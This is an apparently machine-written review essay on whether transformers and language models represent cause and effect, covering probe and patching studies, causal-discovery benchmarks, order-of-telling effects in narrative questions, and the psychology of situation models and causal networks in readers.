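The tests compared the transformer with standard causal discovery methods on simulated systems of up to 50 variables, with about three direct causes each. These methods included the Granger test, which checks whether the past of one series improves forecasts of another. Some of the older methods needed less data when relationships were linear, but the transformer recovered the graph more accurately when there were many variables or long delays, and it kept improving with more data. Graphs read from attention weights were much better in one-layer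 transformers than in deep ones, where attention weights reflected little of the structure. This is another reason to be cautious about graphs from the last layer of the eight-layer Othello model.

The table gives results on three benchmarks based on real measurements. The score is the probability that a true link ranks above a false one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Data | Transformer | Small network without attention | Best of 14 other methods |
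|---|---|---|---|
| Air quality | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Traffic | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Medical | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.82 |

For these data, the paper reduced the transformer to one layer with one head and added a penalty to keep its gradients sparse. A plain two-layer network still beat it on two of the three benchmarks. The theorem applies to any model that fits the data well enough, so the paper's title overstates the role of the transformer.

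If the log omits the pressure, the first assumption fails. A low barometer reading then raises the predicted probability of a storm, so H is positive and the method draws a false arrow from the barometer to the storm. Wang and colleagues tested this kind of failure by hiding 3, 5 or 10 variables in their simulations. The transformer found more false links as the number of hidden variables grew. Accuracy improved substantially when they passed its graph to an algorithm designed for hidden causes.

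They also changed each input by one standard deviation and found that the effect on the prediction closely matched the relevance score. But this intervenes on the model's input, not on the weather. A model that was never given the pressure would forecast more storms if the barometer reading in its input were lowered, so the check would confirm the false arrow from barometer to storm.

### Inferring a common cause

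Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, call the causal roles of activations "within-model" causality and causes in the world "behind-data" causality. They object that the two coincide by design in the experiments by Nichani and colleagues, because a token's cause is always at a fixed position.

In their own data, a parent variable has the value + or −, and each of its two children takes the same value with probability p. With p = 0.9, this is the barometer example, where pressure is the parent. The three tokens appear in random order, so the cause can't be identified from position. The data contain three such families, which have p = 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and share no tokens.

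Mohammadpour and Franke trained 45 transformers with only 4,051 parameters each. For one of the three families, each model got no training in predicting the parent after both children, so it had to generalize from the other two.

The best possible prediction depends on the log-odds of the parent's value. Each child adds λ = log(p / (1 − p)) to these log-odds or subtracts it from them, depending on the child's value.

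| Tokens seen | Log-odds of low pressure | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Low reading | λ | 90% |
| Low reading, storm | 2λ | 98.8% |
| Low reading, no storm | 0 | 50% |

The models' token embeddings reflect these roles. Mohammadpour and Franke split each embedding into a part for the variable, a part for its value, and a part for the combination of the two. The variable part spreads the three variables fairly evenly over a plane and does not set the parent apart. The parent stands out in a second plane, where one direction separates + from − for all three variables and the other separates the parent's values from the children's, which nearly coincide.

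After two tokens, attention roughly averages their embeddings, so two children that agree give about the same position in the second plane as one child, and two that disagree cancel out. This belief coordinate shows which value the evidence favours but not how strongly.

The strength comes from the number of variables seen. If a, b and c are the variable parts of the three embeddings, they sum to zero, so the average of two is

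(a + b) / 2 = −c / 2,

which is shorter than a single one. The model's final normalisation step divides the activation by its overall size, so a shorter activation means a larger belief. In the families where training had left out the parent's prediction, the activation shrank only 67% as much, and the log-odds fell short of 2λ.

To test whether the models use the belief coordinate, the researchers shifted it after one child and read off the predictions for the parent and the other child. Bayes's rule links the two:

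2P(child) − 1 = (2p − 1)(2P(parent) − 1).

With p = 0.9, raising the probability of low pressure from 50% to 90% should raise the probability of a storm from 50% to 82%. The models' predictions closely followed this rule. This is strong evidence that the models use the coordinate as a belief about the common cause, because a direction that merely made one token more likely would change both predictions in the right proportion only by coincidence.

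The common cause is hidden only in a limited sense, because its token appears in every group of three during training. The models only have to do without it until it arrives. Mohammadpour and Franke do not study causes that never appear, which they leave to later work. They also accept that the parent's exact causal role can't be determined from the data. If the barometer caused the pressure and the pressure caused the storm, every combination of the three would be exactly as common as it is when the pressure causes both. The models learn that the barometer and the storm are connected through the pressure, but they can't learn whether the pressure causes the barometer or the reverse.

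### Agents that cope with every change

An agent may need a causal model to act well after its environment changes. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that observes part of its environment and makes a decision, such as a ship's captain who reads the barometer and decides whether to stay in port. Somebody may then change the environment, for example by jamming the barometer at "low". The captain is told about the change but can't practise under the new conditions. If she believes that the barometer causes storms, she will stay in port even when no storm is coming.

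Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent makes the best decision after every change of this kind, its decisions determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that affect its success. The proof finds the points at which the decision switches. Suppose that the captain stays in port whenever the probability of a storm exceeds 60%. Somebody tells her that the pressure will be high, except that with probability r a storm will strike regardless. If x is the probability of a storm under high pressure, she should switch when

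r + (1 − r)x = 0.6.

If she switches at r = 5/9, then x must be 0.1, which is correct. Enough questions like this reveal the whole graph, including arrows between variables the captain can't observe.

The theorem has several conditions:

- The decision must not affect the variables on which its success depends, just as staying in port doesn't change the weather.
- The best decision must depend on the probabilities in the environment.
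- The agent must do well after interventions on every variable, including all common causes, and after random mixtures of these interventions.
- A few finely balanced environments are exceptions.

If the agent's decisions are only nearly optimal, they determine an approximate model, which may omit weak arrows. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to make nearly optimal decisions after such changes.

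Predicting the next token of a fixed text meets the first condition, because the prediction doesn't alter the text. It probably meets the second too. Next-token training doesn't ensure the third, because it rewards accuracy on the training data as they are, not after every possible intervention in the process that produced them. A model trained on barometer logs could reach the lowest possible error and still be wrong about a jammed barometer.

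Richens and Everitt similarly note that no agent can learn a causal model that its training data leave undetermined. Ordinary text may determine more than a barometer log does, because people write about experiments, repairs and accidents, but the theorem doesn't establish whether language models learn from these descriptions. It also doesn't establish how an agent stores its causal model, since "learned" means only that somebody could work out the graph from the agent's decisions.

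The first condition fails when a model's output influences what happens next, as in a conversation. Richens and Everitt expect their result can be extended to such cases. *General agents contain world models* (2025) finds that, for agents that act on their environment, the time horizon matters, because an optimal agent concerned only with immediate results does not need to learn how its actions change the state. Next-token training also scores one step at a time, but the comparison is loose because a good prediction of the next word can depend on what will happen much later.

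### Predictions about a needle turned by hand

Intervening in the world that the data describe can settle questions that the ordinary logs leave unresolved. The table compares the two graphs that fit the barometer data equally well.

| Event | Barometer ← pressure → storm | Barometer → pressure → storm |
|---|---|---|
| Storm after an ordinary low reading | 82% | 82% |
| Low reading after somebody lowers the pressure | 90% | 50% |
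| Storm after somebody turns the needle to "low" | 50% | 82% |

A model could work out the third row from the second. A researcher could train a transformer on logs from many invented worlds, with some worlds for each graph. These logs would include days when somebody changed the pressure but none when somebody turned the needle. Logs about other instruments would have to include interventions on every variable, so that the model could learn what it means to set something by hand. She would then measure the probability the model gives to a storm after somebody turns the needle to "low". A model that only repeats observed associations would give 82% in every world, while one that had inferred the graph would give 50% in worlds where the pressure causes both the needle reading and the storm.

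The model might answer correctly without representing the arrow. To test whether it does represent it, the researcher could give the model one log from each kind of world, with the same readings on the last day, and swap activations between the two runs. If some activations encode the direction of the arrow between barometer and pressure, swapping them should change the answer about the turned needle from 50% to 82%, or from 82% to 50%. The forecast after an ordinary low reading should stay at 82%.

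## Cause and effect in the hidden states of language models

A language model can output the claim that burst pipes make floors wet without inferring it, because the claim appears many times in its training text. In *Causal Parrots* (2023), Matej Zečević and colleagues argued that language models do well on tests of causal knowledge only because the answers are in their training text and the models retrieve them when asked.

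Testing this objection requires causal claims that the model can't have read. Some appear in CLadder, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions published by Zhijing Jin and colleagues in 2023. Each question describes a small causal system and asks about it. The commonsense descriptions agree with common knowledge, the anti-commonsense ones contradict it (for example, smoking prevents lung cancer), and the nonsense ones use made-up words. A model that only retrieves familiar facts should do well on the commonsense questions and badly on the anti-commonsense ones.

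### Right in the activations, wrong in the answer

Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, asked whether a model that answers such questions wrongly might still have the right answer in its activations. After each description they asked either whether c causes e or whether e causes c, keeping everything else the same. They saved the activation h at the last token of the prompt and trained a linear probe on the commonsense items only. The probe estimates the probability of one of the two labels as σ(w·h + b), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. They froze the probe and applied it to 80 anti-commonsense items.

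The table compares the probe with the models' yes-or-no answers. It lists nine models, all from 2024 or earlier, although the paper's text mostly refers to eight. The last column comes from a follow-up check on the same items.

| Model | Probe correct | Model's answer correct | Model answers "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 96.9% | 35.0% | 42.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 99.4% | 47.5% | 100% |
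| Qwen2.5-3B | 98.8% | 46.3% | 87.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.4% | 50.0% | 70.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.4% | 52.5% | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 99.4% | 48.7% | 18.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 50.0% | 92.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 98.1% | 48.7% | 95.0% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 97.5% | 47.5% | 100% |

Ding and Zhang conclude that the activations encode the answer that the evidence supports, while the written answer reflects common sense instead. The gap of about 50 points doesn't shrink as the models get larger. The layer hardly matters, because probes at layers 8 and 16 were also at least 91.9% accurate. When they passed the activations at intermediate layers straight to the model's output step, only 50% to 58% of the resulting answers were correct, so the probe wasn't just reading an answer that the model was already about to give.

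The second half of their conclusion doesn't fit the table. The anti-commonsense items are built so that common sense gives the wrong answer, so a model that relied on it should get nearly all of them wrong, but these models got about half right. Two of them answered "Yes" to every item, which scores 47.5% because "Yes" is correct for 38 of the 80. Qwen2.5-7B did almost as badly on the commonsense items, scoring 53.7%. The models seem to have been bad at this kind of question regardless of the description.

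### What the probe may be reading

The probe's task was easier than the name "causal direction" suggests. It had to distinguish questions asked forwards, such as whether smoking causes lung cancer, from an equal number asked backwards. A description of smoking and lung cancer normally names them in a consistent order, so the probe could succeed by detecting whether the question uses the same order, which requires comparing word positions but not understanding causes. On commonsense items, a probe on Qwen2.5-7B was already 98.8% accurate at layer 4 of 28, which is early for a model to have computed what a passage implies.

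Ding and Zhang ran a control task of the kind Hewitt and Liang proposed. They gave each cause-effect pair a random label, and control probes averaged 64% to 69%. But the forward and backward questions about a pair shared a random label, so the control tests whether a probe can memorise topics. A probe that detects word order would fail the control and pass the real task.

The two columns of scores also seem to come from different tasks. The models' scores must come from the benchmark's own questions, because the right answer was "Yes" for just under half the items. It would always have been "Yes" if the models had been asked only whether the stated cause produces the stated effect. The probe, however, was sorting forward questions from backward ones. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the probe's label is partly confounded with the format of the question, and they base their argument on later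 experiments instead.

Some of those experiments suggest that the probe depends heavily on wording. The items were rewritten in five ways, including a passive version and a Chinese one. A new probe for each wording was at least 95% accurate, but a probe trained on one wording and tested on another averaged 67.2%, with several results at chance. The best evidence for something more general comes from a probe trained on CLadder's commonsense items and tested on CounterBench, a benchmark with made-up words. Its scores on two kinds of question were 84% and 91% at layer 24, but 51% and 61% at layer 16.

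### Removing, shifting and replacing

To test whether Qwen2.5-7B uses the direction, Ding and Zhang subtracted the backward question's activation from the forward question's for many commonsense pairs and found the direction V along which these differences are largest. They then removed V from the activations at layer 27 and measured how differently the model continued the two questions. If p and q are the probabilities of each possible next token after the two questions, the measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

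D = Σ p log(p / q),

which is zero when the model treats both questions alike. Before the removal, D averaged 0.172 over 30 pairs.

| What they removed | Change in D |
|---|---|
| Direction from commonsense pairs | −96.3% |
| Direction from nonsense pairs | −31.7% |
| All linear information about the label | −21.6% |
| Random direction | +0.7% |

The contrast with the random direction was almost guaranteed. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction carries almost none of the difference between two activations, while V is by definition the direction that carries the most. Removing V near the end of the network should make the outputs alike whatever the difference is about. The nonsense pairs are a fairer comparison, and for them removing the direction reduced D by about a third. The experiment shows that the difference between the two questions is concentrated in one direction,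 but that direction could still represent word order.

Shifting activations along V barely changed accuracy on the 80 anti-commonsense items, which started at 50.0% and stayed between 48.7% and 51.2%. The main shift was small, from the anti-commonsense average of 24.1 to the commonsense average of 26.3, while individual items vary by about 4. A larger shift, to 33.8, didn't improve accuracy either. If V separates forward questions from backward ones, there is no reason to expect that making an item more like a commonsense item would correct its answer. A more informative test would have been to give each question the V value of its reversed partner and see whether "Yes" became "No".

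Finally, they replaced the whole activation at the last token. For each of 42 items that Qwen2.5-7B got wrong, they inserted the activation from a commonsense item that it got right, usually one with the same type of causal graph. This corrected 24 answers (57%). Activations from other items chosen at random corrected 13 (31%), and adding the average difference between the two groups corrected 8 (19%).

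Ding and Zhang take this as evidence that the full activation carries enough information to correct most of the errors. However, they describe layer 27 as the model's last block, after which the model only converts the activation into token probabilities. Replacing the last token's activation there replaces the model's answer with the donor's. An answer then counts as corrected whenever the donor's answer is also right for the original item, which should happen about half the time for yes-or-no questions. Patching at a middle layer would avoid this problem, because the model would still have to combine the new activation with the original description.

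### Direct causes and common causes

A stronger experiment in the same paper separates causes from correlations. Ding and Zhang wrote six sets of 24 short descriptions for Qwen2.5-14B. In some, a directly causes b. In others, a and b have a common cause, like the barometer and the storm, or merely occur together. In others still, the text uses the word "cause" even though the evidence it gives contradicts this. Two of the sets give identical probabilities for a and b and differ only in what happens when somebody intervenes.

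The model output "Yes" for all 48 direct causes and "No" for the other 96 cases, and Mistral-7B did the same. So these models can use a written report of an intervention to tell a direct cause from a common cause, at least in a fixed template. These ordinary answers are probably the paper's best evidence against the causal-parrot view.

The probe was also right every time, but this adds little evidence. It read the last layer of a model that was about to answer correctly, so it may only have detected the coming "Yes" or "No". When the researchers left both intervention sets out of its training, the probe identified only 8.3% of the direct causes in them, although the model still answered every one correctly. A probe that had learned a general code for "direct cause" should have worked on these sets too. In an earlier set of 20 descriptions of common causes, the probe classified all 20 as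 direct causes, which Ding and Zhang attribute to ambiguous wording.

In a version for Qwen2.5-7B with several wordings, the accuracy of the answers fell to 37.5% when the description mentioned the intervention first and described only a correlation. Rohekar and colleagues tried to recover a graph from attention, but the probe in these experiments recovers at most one answer about one pair of variables.

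### Whichever comes first

Word order may mislead a probe, and it can mislead a model too. *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference* reports an experiment with Llama-2-7B, a model from 2023. The experimenters invented a causal graph of 100 events called "event1", "event2" and so on, so that the model couldn't have read about them. They wrote 40,000 short texts about which event preceded which, and trained the model further on most of them. One version of the training data always named the earlier event first ("X preceded Y"), and the other gave the same information but always named the earlier event second ("Y followed X").

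The experimenters then had the model choose between "X causes Y", "Y causes X" and no causal relation. The causal statement could be worded in either order. The table shows how often the model chose X as the cause.

| Training sentences | Tested as "X causes Y" | Tested as "Y is caused by X" |
|---|---|---|
| "X preceded Y" | 92.59% | 1.85% |
| "Y followed X" | 0% | 100% |

The model accepted the causal claim only when the claim named the events in the same order as the training sentences. Llama-2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters behaved the same way. The paper calls this reliance on order the position heuristic.

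The model may not have formed any belief about causes, although the name suggests a mistaken one. The test scored each statement by the probability of its last event number given the words before it. If training on "event1 preceded event2" only strengthens a one-way link from "event1" to "event2", the model will favour any sentence that starts with event1 and ends with event2, whatever verb connects them. Berglund and colleagues found the same one-way recall with invented composers.

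The heuristic was easy to weaken. When as few as 10% of the training sentences used the opposite order, the model relied on position much less. With both orders mixed evenly, Llama-2-7B could draw some correct conclusions:

- From "X preceded Y", it inferred that Y did not cause X in 76.9% of cases, where guessing would give 50%.
- From statements that two events happened in different places, it inferred that neither caused the other in 84.5% of cases, against 33.3% for guessing.
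- From statements that Y would not have happened without X, it inferred that X caused Y in only 28.7% of cases, slightly below the 33.3% for guessing.

The last result is the most damaging, because "If the pipe had not burst, the floor would not have been wet" states a cause about as plainly as English can without the word "cause", and the 70-billion-parameter model did no better than chance at using such statements. With the mixed training data, models also made the mistake described at the start, taking an earlier event to be the cause of a later one. The experimenters could reduce this mistake by adding sentences that stated which events did and didn't cause each other. The model then tended to choose "no causal relation" for new pairs, which was more cautious but wrong, since all the test pairs were causes and effects in the hidden graph.

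These experiments concern what a model stores in its weights. A model may do better when the facts are in the prompt, as with the reversal curse.

### Stories told backwards

In *LLMs Struggle to Balance Reasoning and World Knowledge in Causal Narrative Understanding*, the conference version of *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives*, Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) put the facts in the prompt. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-8B, all released in 2024. Each story described a chain of 4 to 20 events, with one sentence explicitly stating each link. For the chain art exhibition → wine tasting → charity fundraiser, the backward version first said that the wine tasting had made the fundraiser possible, and then that the exhibition had led to the wine tasting. Three graduate students who hadn't seen the chains reconstructed over 98% of a sample of 150 chains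 from the stories alone.

GPT-4o answered questions such as "Did the exhibition cause the fundraiser?" very well when the story told events in the order they happened. Its accuracy fell when the story told them in reverse, and fell further as the chains of events got longer. Neither step-by-step reasoning nor worked examples helped much. The model often said that the first event mentioned was the cause.

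The researchers got much better results by asking the model to write out the story's whole causal graph, then using a program to read the answers off the graph. This raised accuracy on backward stories by roughly 50%, to the level for forward stories. But the improvement disappeared when they gave the graph back to the model along with the story and asked the same question again.

Yamin and colleagues also tested stories that conflict with what a model learned in training. They took chains of causes from CauseNet, a database of causal claims collected from the web, and asked the model which effects would be atypical. The model judged about 5% of the relations atypical. One chain, for instance, led from the erosion of a stream's banks to higher prices. They then compared 100 stories that contained such a conflict with 100 that didn't, all told forwards so that order couldn't cause the errors.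 Some stories used sentences written by a model, and others used the original web sentences. The table gives average accuracy, apparently for GPT-4o, the main text's focus.

| Stories | Direct question | Step-by-step reasoning | Read off the extracted graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written, no conflict | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Model-written, conflict | 67.2% | 73.1% | 98.7% |
| From the web, no conflict | 90.9% | 89.2% | 97.9% |
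| From the web, conflict | 52.1% | 57.6% | 93.2% |

The causal-parrot argument predicts this pattern for the direct questions, but not the results in the last column. A model that could only repeat familiar causes shouldn't be able to write out an unfamiliar chain correctly.

Some of the errors may also be less clear-cut. In another story, a stressful job causes lack of sleep, which causes euphoria, which improves a woman's thinking. A careful reader might hesitate when asked whether the stressful job made her happier, because people don't always call the first link in a long chain a cause of the last. The graduate students reconstructed chains but didn't answer the yes-or-no questions, so nobody knows how often people would have agreed with the answer key.

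Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support*, tested the order of telling on shorter texts by writing two versions of each, one with the cause first and one with the effect first. The six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1, also date from 2024 or earlier. Putting the effect first significantly lowered the performance of only some models. The drop was largest when the text only hinted at the cause with a phrase like "gave rise to" or "stemmed from", and smaller with a word like "because". Extra material between the cause and the effect lowered performance more than the same amount before or after them.

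Wu and colleagues think that such failures are unavoidable. A language model predicts each word from all the words before it, so it computes

P(x) = P(x₁) P(x₂ | x₁) … P(x_T | x₁, …, x_(T−1)),

whereas a causal graph breaks a joint probability into terms that depend only on each variable's direct causes, or parents:

P(X₁, …, X_n) = Π P(X_i | parents of X_i).

In Dana's case, the first formula makes the slip depend on the burst and the wet floor, while the second makes it depend on the wet floor alone. The two are compatible because the first formula holds for every probability distribution, including one that a causal graph produces. A model that has learned that only the floor matters can take the burst as an input and give it no weight. Nichani and colleagues proved that next-word training leads a simple transformer to do something close to this. The argument shows that predicting words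 doesn't require a causal graph, which is weaker than the claim in the title.

### Four stories about a pipe

Dana's story tells the effect before the cause, but a model could still identify the cause correctly from common sense alone. Four one-sentence stories separate common sense from the order of telling. Each is followed by the question "Did the wet floor make the pipe burst?"

| Story | Right answer | From common sense | From order of telling |
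|---|---|---|---|
| A pipe burst, which made the floor wet. | No | No | No |
| The floor was wet because a pipe had burst. | No | No | Yes |
| The floor was wet, which made a pipe burst. | Yes | No | Yes |
| A pipe burst because the floor had been wet. | Yes | No | No |

The conflict stories of Yamin and colleagues match the third row, where common sense and the order of telling suggest opposite answers. Since the models were often wrong on them, prior knowledge must have outweighed the order of telling at least some of the time. The fourth row should be the hardest, because both shortcuts give the wrong answer. Yamin and colleagues told all their conflict stories forwards, so they didn't test that case.

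### Whether and which way

In both main studies, models did badly when asked *whether* one thing caused another and well when asked *which* was the cause, though neither study was designed to show this. Ding and Zhang gave Qwen2.5-7B the same anti-commonsense descriptions with different ways of answering. The model was correct 26.3% of the time on "Did c cause e?", where the right answer was always "Yes", and 98.8% of the time when it had to choose between "c → e" and "e → c".

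The correct arrow seems to have always been option A, so a preference for "A" could have inflated the second score. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because the same model chose A less than 40% of the time when the options were "A. Yes" and "B. No", with A again correct. Qwen2.5-7B without instruction training showed the same gap, and its yes-or-no answers were nearly as bad on commonsense descriptions (38.8% correct) as on anti-commonsense ones (31.2%).

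Asking for a graph may have worked for Yamin and colleagues for a similar reason. The graph extracted from their synthetic stories was a list in which every event counts as a cause of all later events. In such a list, erosion can cause higher prices, or higher prices can cause erosion, but the two can't be unrelated, as prior knowledge suggests they are. When the stories had branching graphs, in which some events are unrelated, extracting a graph no longer helped much.

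In both studies, giving the model its own correct result didn't improve its yes-or-no answers. Ding and Zhang turned the arrow Qwen2.5-7B had chosen into a sentence and added it to the prompt, but the model still said "Yes" only 11.3% of the time when asked about the "real" cause. Solved examples with written reasoning raised this to 78.7%, though the researchers credit a rule the examples taught. It looks as if these models could follow which event a text presents as the cause, but often treated "Did it cause this?" as a question about the real world. That reading is partly reasonable, since someone who has just read that a wet floor made a pipe burst might also say no because they don't believe it.

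A question about what would have happened is harder to misread. After each of the four stories, a researcher could ask whether the pipe would still have burst if someone had dried the floor the day before. The answer is yes for the first two stories and no for the last two. The question doesn't contain the word "cause", and the order in which it names the events doesn't give away the answer. If a probe or patch has identified the causal arrow between the floor and the pipe, at a layer early enough for the model still to use it, intervening there should change the answers to both this question and the original one.

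As of October 2026, the models behind all these results are about two years old or older, so their error rates shouldn't be applied to current models.

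## How people represent stories and causes

Someone who reads about Dana's kitchen will soon forget the exact words but still know why she slipped. Psychologists call what the reader remembers a situation model, a mental representation of what a text describes rather than of its wording. Unlike a schema, which is general knowledge such as what burst pipes usually do, this situation model is about one pipe on one night. Until the early 1980s, many psychologists thought readers stored only a representation of the text, according to *Situation Models in Language Comprehension and Memory* (Zwaan and Radvansky, 1998), a review of fifteen years of research.

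### Turtles on a log

A 1972 experiment shows that people remember the situation a text describes, not just its wording. Some people heard that three turtles were resting on a floating log while a fish swam beneath them. Others heard that the turtles were beside the log. A later memory test included a sentence that replaced "beneath them" with "beneath it". People who had heard "on" often thought they had heard the new sentence before, while people who had heard "beside" rarely did. The wording changed in the same way for both groups, but only for the first group did the old and new sentences describe the same situation, because a fish that swims beneath turtles on a log also swims beneath the log.

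Probe designers could copy this method, because it changes the wording equally in both conditions but changes the situation in only one.

Another experiment separated the order of events from the order in which a text described them. Readers learned a four-step procedure in which the middle two steps were to be done at the same time, though the text had to describe them one after the other. When a picture showed the two steps side by side, readers linked both equally strongly to the first step and to the last. When the picture showed them in sequence, as the text did, readers linked one more strongly to the first step and the other more strongly to the last. So people can represent the order of events separately from the order of sentences, but they don't always do it without help.

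Situation models should also be similar whether people read a story or watch it. Students who understood written stories well also tended to understand spoken stories (a correlation of 0.92) and picture stories (0.82) well. Zwaan and Radvansky think the shared skill is probably the ability to build a coherent situation model. Attention or general intelligence could produce similar correlations, so the turtle experiment is better evidence for situation models.

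### Five dimensions

Rolf Zwaan, Mark Langston and Arthur Graesser proposed the event-indexing model in *The Construction of Situation Models in Narrative Comprehension* (1995). In this model, the reader builds a representation of the story from events and indexes each one on five dimensions: time, space, cause, intention and protagonist. A reader would index Dana's three events roughly like this.

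| | Wet floor | Burst pipe | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | When the story opens | Earlier, in the night | After the floor got wet |
| Space | Kitchen | Not stated, presumably nearby | Presumably the kitchen |
| Cause | Unknown at first | Explains the wet floor | Explained by the wet floor |
| Intention | None | None | None |
| Protagonist | None | None | Dana |

In Zwaan and Radvansky's account, a reader assembles such a model by connecting a *current* model of the clause she is reading to an *integrated* model of everything before it. A new event is easier to connect when it shares more indexes with the relevant parts of the integrated model. At "A pipe had burst in the night", the story jumps back in time, but the new event supplies a missing cause. At "Dana slipped", the reader has to add a new person and link the floor to her fall. After the last sentence, she stores the complete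 model in long-term memory.

Zwaan, Langston and Graesser tested the model by having readers group verbs from a story that seemed to belong together. The groups matched the five dimensions well. Most of the other evidence comes from reading times, because a clause that doesn't fit the integrated model should take longer to read:

- **Time.** Zwaan found in 1996 that readers took longer over a sentence that began "An hour later" than over one that began "A moment later".
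- **Space.** People read descriptions of how four objects were arranged. They were slower when a sentence mentioned none of the objects they had already placed.
- **Cause.** People read the second sentence of a pair fastest when the first was an obvious cause of it, more slowly when the link took some working out, and slowest when there was no link.
- **Protagonist.** Readers slowed down when a character introduced as a vegetarian ordered a hamburger several sentences later.

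The evidence that readers track characters' intentions comes from memory. Readers of a story in which Betty decides to knit a sweater can retrieve that goal more easily while she is still knitting than after she has finished.

Zwaan and Radvansky complain that researchers usually studied one dimension at a time, often without controlling for the others. This is a serious weakness because the dimensions tend to change together. A story that jumps ahead by an hour has often moved to another room as well, so readers who slow down after the jump may be responding to the change of time, the change of place, or both.

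### One change at a time, or all at once

According to the event-indexing model, readers update only what has changed. In event segmentation theory, which Jeffrey Zacks and colleagues set out in 2007, the updating is more drastic. A person who watches or reads about an activity keeps a model of the current event in mind and uses it to predict what comes next. The model stays stable until its predictions suddenly get worse. The person then discards it and builds a new one, and experiences the change as the end of one event and the start of another. Researchers study these boundaries by asking people to press a button whenever one meaningful unit of activity ends and another begins, and people agree fairly well about where the boundaries are.

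The two theories make different predictions about Dana's second sentence, which moves the time to the night before but doesn't explicitly leave the kitchen. If readers update one dimension at a time, they should still find it easy to remember where the story is set. If they start a new model, everything in the old one, including the setting, should become harder to retrieve. Starting a new model looks wasteful in a flashback, since the reader needs the wet floor to see what the burst pipe explains, though she could still retrieve it from memory.

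*Situation models in naturalistic comprehension* reviews behavioural and brain data and concludes that different forms of updating depend on specific mechanisms, which allows for both kinds of updating. It also concludes that readers routinely use perceptual and motor representations to understand stories. If that is right, a reader's model of Dana's fall includes something like seeing or feeling a fall, as well as facts about it.

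### Readers and space

Researchers had studied space more than any other dimension, but Zwaan and Radvansky found no strong evidence that readers keep track of it unless someone asks them to. They thought the evidence of spontaneous tracking was strong for time, and for causes they found "a great deal of converging evidence". Readers also follow protagonists closely. These findings aren't a measured ranking of all five dimensions, but among those that researchers had tested most directly, the evidence of spontaneous tracking was weakest for space.

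Bower and Morrow, in *Mental Models in Narrative Comprehension*, seem to disagree. They write that readers focus on characters' movements, and that this makes nearby parts of the mental model easier to access. In experiments of this kind, people memorised a map of a building and its objects, then read about a character walking through the rooms. Now and then they saw the names of two objects and had to decide whether both were in the same room. They answered fastest about the room the character was in, and more slowly about the room she had just left or one she had passed through. In one version, they also answered faster about objects in a room the character was only thinking about.

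These readers had memorised a map and knew that questions about locations were coming, so the experiments show what people can do rather than what they normally do. A simpler experiment, without a map, compared two stories. In one, John put on his sweatshirt before jogging, and in the other he took it off. Two sentences later, readers recognised the word "sweatshirt" more slowly if he had taken it off. However, a sweatshirt that John is wearing is also more relevant to what happens next, so its distance from him may not explain the difference.

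Gurnee and Tegmark's probes of language models recovered knowledge of where cities are. People also have this knowledge, but it is different from keeping track of where Dana is standing. Finding a map in language models before anyone had found much about how they represent causes therefore doesn't show that they differ from people in this respect.

### Causal networks

An event often has several causes, and one cause can have several effects. Tom Trabasso, Paul van den Broek and their colleagues therefore represented a story as a network of events. They used a counterfactual test to decide whether event A was a cause of event B, and drew an arrow from A to B if, in the circumstances of the story, B would not have happened without A.

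Dana's story is too short to show much, so the table uses the longer version with the church clock and the dry tap.

| Event | What would not have happened without it | Direct links | On the path to the slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock strikes three | Nothing else | 0 | No |
| Pipe bursts | Wet floor, dry tap, slip | 2 | Yes |
| Floor gets wet | Slip | 2 | Yes |
| Tap runs dry | Nothing else | 1 | No |
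| Dana slips | Nothing else | 1 | Yes |

Under the test, the burst has three effects but only two direct links, because the burst made Dana slip only by wetting the floor. The clock has no effects, although it came first. Questions like these belong to Pearl's third level.

Trabasso and van den Broek reported in 1985 that people remembered an event better if it had more direct links and if it lay on the chain of causes running through the story. In the same year, Trabasso and Linda Sperry found that the same two properties predicted how important readers judged an event to be. In Dana's story, people should therefore remember the burst and the wet floor best and the clock worst, and should forget the dry tap sooner than the slip.

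The researchers drew these networks themselves, so a correlation with recall doesn't prove that readers form the same networks in their minds. An event with many links may also get more attention from the story's author. Reading experiments provide more direct evidence. In one set, people read that Mark had either poured a bucket of water on a bonfire or placed the bucket beside it, and then that the fire went out. They were quicker to answer "Does water extinguish fire?" after the first version, probably because they had already used this fact to connect the two sentences.

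Another claim of the network theory is that readers look for causes beyond the previous sentence, and several studies support it. Readers of the original fourteen-word story would have to do this, because "Dana slipped" comes straight after the sentence about the pipe, but its direct cause is the wet floor in the first sentence.

Stronger links don't always improve memory. In experiments with pairs of sentences, people recalled the second sentence best when it was moderately related to the first. Readers understand a strong link without effort and find nothing to infer from an unrelated pair, so only moderately related pairs lead them to work out a connection themselves. This advantage disappeared when people had to write a linking sentence for every pair, which supports this explanation. Recall may also be worse in stories where nearly everything is connected.

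An eye-tracking study found that readers start looking for a causal connection as soon as they reach "because". The word improves understanding and memory when the two events are plausibly related, but it had no benefit in a sentence such as "Susan called the doctor because the baby played in his playpen". So people also rely on what they already know about causes, and a story in which a wet floor makes a pipe burst should be harder for them too.

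Readers are less consistent about predicting effects. If they read that a businessman hasn't noticed a banana peel, they may expect him to slip, but this expectation fades quickly unless the text supports it. Many readers probably don't predict the fall in Dana's story before the last sentence. They infer its cause after reading that it happened.

### Imagining the ball that wasn't hit

The counterfactual test gives a yes or a no, but people often think of causes as a matter of degree. The psychologist Tobias Gerstenberg and his colleagues explain such judgements by simulation. To judge whether A caused B, a person imagines the same scene without A and estimates how likely it is that B would have turned out differently:

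P(B′ ≠ B | what actually happened, with A removed).

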